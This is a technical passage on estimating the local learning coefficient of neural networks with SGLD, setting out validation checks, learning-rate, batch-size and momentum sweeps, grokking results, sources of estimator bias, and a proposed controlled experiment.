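This works because a Langevin sampler at temperature τ has an average excess loss of λτ, and here τ = 1/(nβ). The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average of nL at this temperature is about nL(w*) + λ log n, the leading part of the free energy. To save computation, Lau and colleagues average the minibatch losses that SGLD already computes.

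For a classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, log n is 10.8 and nβ is 4,621. If the trained network has a loss of 0.002 and the losses after burn-in average 0.102, λ̂ is 4,621 × 0.1, or about 462. A quadratic bowl with 924 curved directions would give the same value. The theory also predicts a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 5 here.

λ is defined by what happens as the loss tolerance shrinks to zero, but the sampler runs well above zero. Lau and colleagues got values around 1,000 for a network that misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 of its 60,000 training digits. At the standard temperature, that means the sampled networks had an average loss about 0.18 above the trained one. λ̂ is therefore a measurement at that loss level, and it equals λ only if the volume law already holds there.

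### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the best test of λ̂, because Aoyagi (2024) derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared λ̂ with this formula for randomly generated networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. Lau and colleagues found that the agreement held at minima reached by SGD, not just at randomly chosen ones. In a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and rejects inaccurate steps. The two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

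These checks support the estimator when the sampler is well tuned. A step size that is too small keeps the sampler from reaching equilibrium and makes λ̂ too low, while one that is too large makes λ̂ too high or causes the chain to diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend a step size at which an exact sampler would accept 90 to 95% of steps. Their guide mistakenly says to increase the step size when acceptance is too low, when it should be decreased. They have not proved that λ̂ converges to the local λ, but they conjecture that it does under suitable conditions on γ.

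### Sweeps of learning rate, batch size and momentum

The latest version of the paper by Lau and colleagues reports sweeps for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss.

| Varied | Range | Held fixed | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | higher rate, lower λ̂ |
| batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | smaller batch, lower λ̂ |
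| momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | more momentum, lower λ̂ |

Five networks were trained at each setting. Test accuracy rose as the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ fell. The learning-rate and batch-size sweeps led to very similar conclusions when repeated with a momentum of 0.9. The size of the effect is shown only as curves. Training loss got close to zero in most runs, but it wasn't matched between runs.

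All these trends go in the direction that a preference for low λ predicts. The batch-size sweep is the best evidence that noise is responsible, because the learning rate and the number of steps stayed the same. In the learning-rate sweep, the product of learning rate and steps ranged from 150 to 6,000, so the runs with the highest learning rate effectively trained 40 times as long as those with the lowest. Even without noise, a higher learning rate also lowers the stability limit on curvature, 2/η, which fell from 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 to 10 at 0.2.

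Lau and colleagues also trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits, using either SGD or entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to lower the local free energy. Over 80 runs each, entropy-SGD ended at lower λ̂ than SGD. This is a useful positive control because it shows that λ̂ responds to an optimiser designed to lower free energy, but it doesn't show that ordinary SGD also favours low free energy. They say that the role of λ as a bias is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to SGD.

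The runs on the moons dataset ended clustered at low λ̂, but they provide little evidence about how noise affects λ̂ because Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared them at a single noise level. In their experiments on handwritten digits, λ̂ was strongly correlated with the total distance the weights had moved. A sweep that changes this distance may change λ̂ for that reason.

### Results from grokking

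Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. It allows a cleaner comparison within a single run, since the training accuracy barely changes while the solution does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks λ̂ in networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation that learn addition modulo a prime p. With p = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, λ̂ averaged over 100 random seeds rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed.

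The Hessian trace followed λ̂ closely until the end of the transition, but then the trace began to rise while λ̂ kept falling to a plateau. So λ̂ can carry information that the trace lacks, and a fall in λ̂ late in training need not come from label-noise-style drift toward a smaller trace. However, these runs used a small weight decay, which simplified the network after the transition, according to the paper. The paper also reports that the λ̂ curves tracked the severity of grokking as hyperparameters changed, but this doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise.

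The final λ̂ grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, even though networks of every width eventually generalised. This counts against a strong preference for low λ, because a wide network could have reached a lower λ by copying a narrow network's solution and leaving its other neurons dead. The learning rate was very low, so stronger noise might have given a different result.

### How λ̂ can fall without a preference for low free energy

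Differences in training loss can by themselves change λ̂. With cross-entropy, a correctly classified example with a large margin z has a loss of about e^(−z), and the curvature of the loss with respect to z is also about e^(−z). If the training loss falls tenfold, the curvature also falls about tenfold, unless the output gradients grow. Longer training therefore flattens the loss around the final weights, which can lower λ̂ at a fixed temperature. Once the network fits every label, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, so there is no local λ for the estimate to converge to.

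**Endpoints that are not minima.** If gradient noise leaves the last iterate w* slightly above the minimum loss, L(w*) is too high and λ̂ is too low. At nβ = 4,621, an excess loss of 0.001 lowers λ̂ by 4.6. Noisier runs end further above the minimum, so this error alone can produce the observed trend. The error disappears in runs that reach zero training loss, where minibatch noise vanishes.

A slope causes a similar error. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works it out for a loss that is exactly linear with gradient g. The pull toward w* then lets the sampler settle at a lower loss than it started from, and λ̂ converges to

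−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 4,621, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, this is about −2,100. A chain of 3,000 steps at the step size used for the ResNet-18, 2 × 10⁻⁷, would have covered little of that distance, so its error would be about −0.6. With a gradient of length 0.1, the same chain's error would be about −61.

In the weight-decay sweeps of Lau and colleagues, stronger weight decay went with lower λ̂, but they left the penalty out of the loss when they estimated λ̂. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the cross-entropy still has a nonzero gradient, which balances the penalty's gradient and lowers λ̂.

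A sampling chain can be too short to reach equilibrium. In a direction where the loss is ½hw², the sampler's variance after k steps is about a fraction 1 − e^(−νnβhk) of its equilibrium value. For the ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues used chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps and kept the last 10%. The table gives model calculations, not measurements, from applying the update rule for 3,000 steps with γ = 1 and the full training set.

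| Loss along one direction | Contribution to λ | Contribution to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| ½hw² with h = 100 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| ½hw² with h = 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| ½hw² with h = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| ½hw² with h = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.005 |

At these settings, λ̂ counts steep directions correctly but mostly misses flat ones, including directions of higher-order degeneracy. A direction with small h contributes in proportion to h, so the sum over flat directions is proportional to their share of the Hessian trace. A drift toward a smaller trace, which label noise produces without changing λ, would then lower λ̂. The linear networks are a poor guide to this error because, for those with ten million parameters, νnβk was about 26 times as large as for the ResNet-18, so the sampler could equilibrate in directions 26 times as flat.

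**Symmetries.** Rescaling the weights without changing the network's function leaves λ unchanged but can change λ̂. Furman and Lau found that λ̂ stayed constant under rescaling of ReLU layers if they adapted the sampler's step size to each layer. Lau and colleagues set the per-layer step sizes by hand, because a single step size would have to be prohibitively small. The ResNet-18 sweeps used the plain sampler.

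This matters because ResNet-18 has normalization layers, so gradient noise makes the norms of many of its weights grow. Doubling the norm divides the curvature by four. In the model behind the table, a direction with h = 1 would then contribute 0.24 to λ̂ instead of 0.46, though neither the function nor λ has changed. A larger η or a smaller B would also lower λ̂ by making these norms grow more.

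**Minibatch noise in the estimator.** Random minibatches add noise to both the gradients that drive the sampler and the losses averaged to compute λ̂. At the ResNet-18 settings, where the sampler uses batches of 2,048, the gradient noise in a given direction equals the injected noise only if the variance of the per-example gradient in that direction reaches about 1,900. Noise in the losses averages out, so it makes λ̂ less precise but doesn't bias it.

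The noise does bias another estimator, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean: λ ≈ (nβ)² Var(L). It doesn't require L(w*), which makes it useful for checkpoints that aren't minima. But minibatch losses vary even when the parameters stay fixed, and this variation adds to Var(L). Cai proposes evaluating the loss on several independent minibatches at each sampled point, estimating how much of the variance comes from the minibatches, and subtracting it.

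In five networks trained on handwritten digits, correcting for minibatch noise removed 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The corrected estimate reached its lowest point in the middle of training and then rose, while the raw estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, so minibatch noise had reversed the late trend. The correction does not fix errors in the sampler, and the corrected variance still depends on γ and responds to a slope as well as to degeneracy.

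**Dead and duplicated neurons.** These lower λ itself, so the fall in λ̂ is real, but it says nothing about why SGD reached such a point. For the modular addition networks, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

for K hidden neurons in general position, and suggests replacing K with the number of distinct nonzero neurons when some are dead or duplicated. With p = 53, each neuron accounts for 79.

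The suggested replacement slightly overstates the effect because it omits the higher-order terms that a spare neuron leaves in the loss. In the earlier linear network with one spare unit, the same kind of count gives λ = 6, but the true value is 7. In the modular addition network, a neuron whose weights are all zero can still contribute up to 26.5, so a neuron's collapse to zero lowers λ by between 52.5 and 79. Chen and colleagues usually found fewer independent neurons at higher learning rates, so stochastic collapse alone could make λ̂ fall as the learning rate rises.

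### A controlled test

The first step is to check the estimator on the linear network with a spare unit, where a reliable sampler should recover both values of λ, 7 and 10.5. On the larger network, one would then lengthen the chain, halve the step size and vary γ until λ̂ stops changing.

The main experiment could use a network with GELU activations, no normalization layers and no weight decay, trained on the squared loss. This choice avoids the kinks of ReLU, growth in weight norm, collapse caused by weight decay, and the missing minimum of cross-entropy. Learning rate and batch size would vary together:

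| T = η/B | η = 0.025 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00039 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
| 0.000098 | B = 256 | B = 512 | B = 1,024 |

The product of η and the number of steps would be the same for all runs. A short phase of full-batch gradient descent with a small step size would then bring each run to the valley floor, and the comparison would include only runs that end at the same training loss. If λ̂ depends only on T, it should be roughly constant along each row and lower in the row with the higher T. A change along a row would suggest an effect of finite step size, such as the 2/η limit on curvature. Full-batch gradient descent at the same three learning rates would measure that effect without minibatch noise.

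The next control replaces minibatch noise with isotropic noise by training the network with SGLD from the same initial weights, using full-batch gradients and several strengths of added noise. These training runs are separate from the short SGLD chains that estimate λ̂ afterward. One would compare SGD with the SGLD runs that had the same average training loss while the noise was on. If λ̂ falls only under SGD, a tempered posterior does not explain the fall.

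Counting dead and duplicate neurons would test the role of collapse. The count should come directly from the weights, as Chen and colleagues did it, rather than from λ̂. One would then delete the dead neurons, merge exact duplicates by adding their outgoing weights, and estimate λ̂ again in the smaller networks. For near-duplicates, one would also need to check that merging them barely changes the loss.

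| Cause of the lower λ̂ | SGLD training control | After deleting and merging neurons |
|---|---|---|
| SGD samples a tempered posterior | λ̂ falls here too | the gap can remain |
| stochastic collapse | no comparable fall | the gap mostly closes |
| smaller Hessian trace and a short chain | depends on the curvature reached | the gap closes when the chain is longer |

Rejecting the tempered-posterior explanation with the SGLD control is easier than confirming it. Similar values of λ̂ would not prove that SGD and SGLD sample the same distribution, because isotropic noise and label noise can lead to the same degenerate point for different reasons, as they did where the valleys of w₁²w₂² cross.
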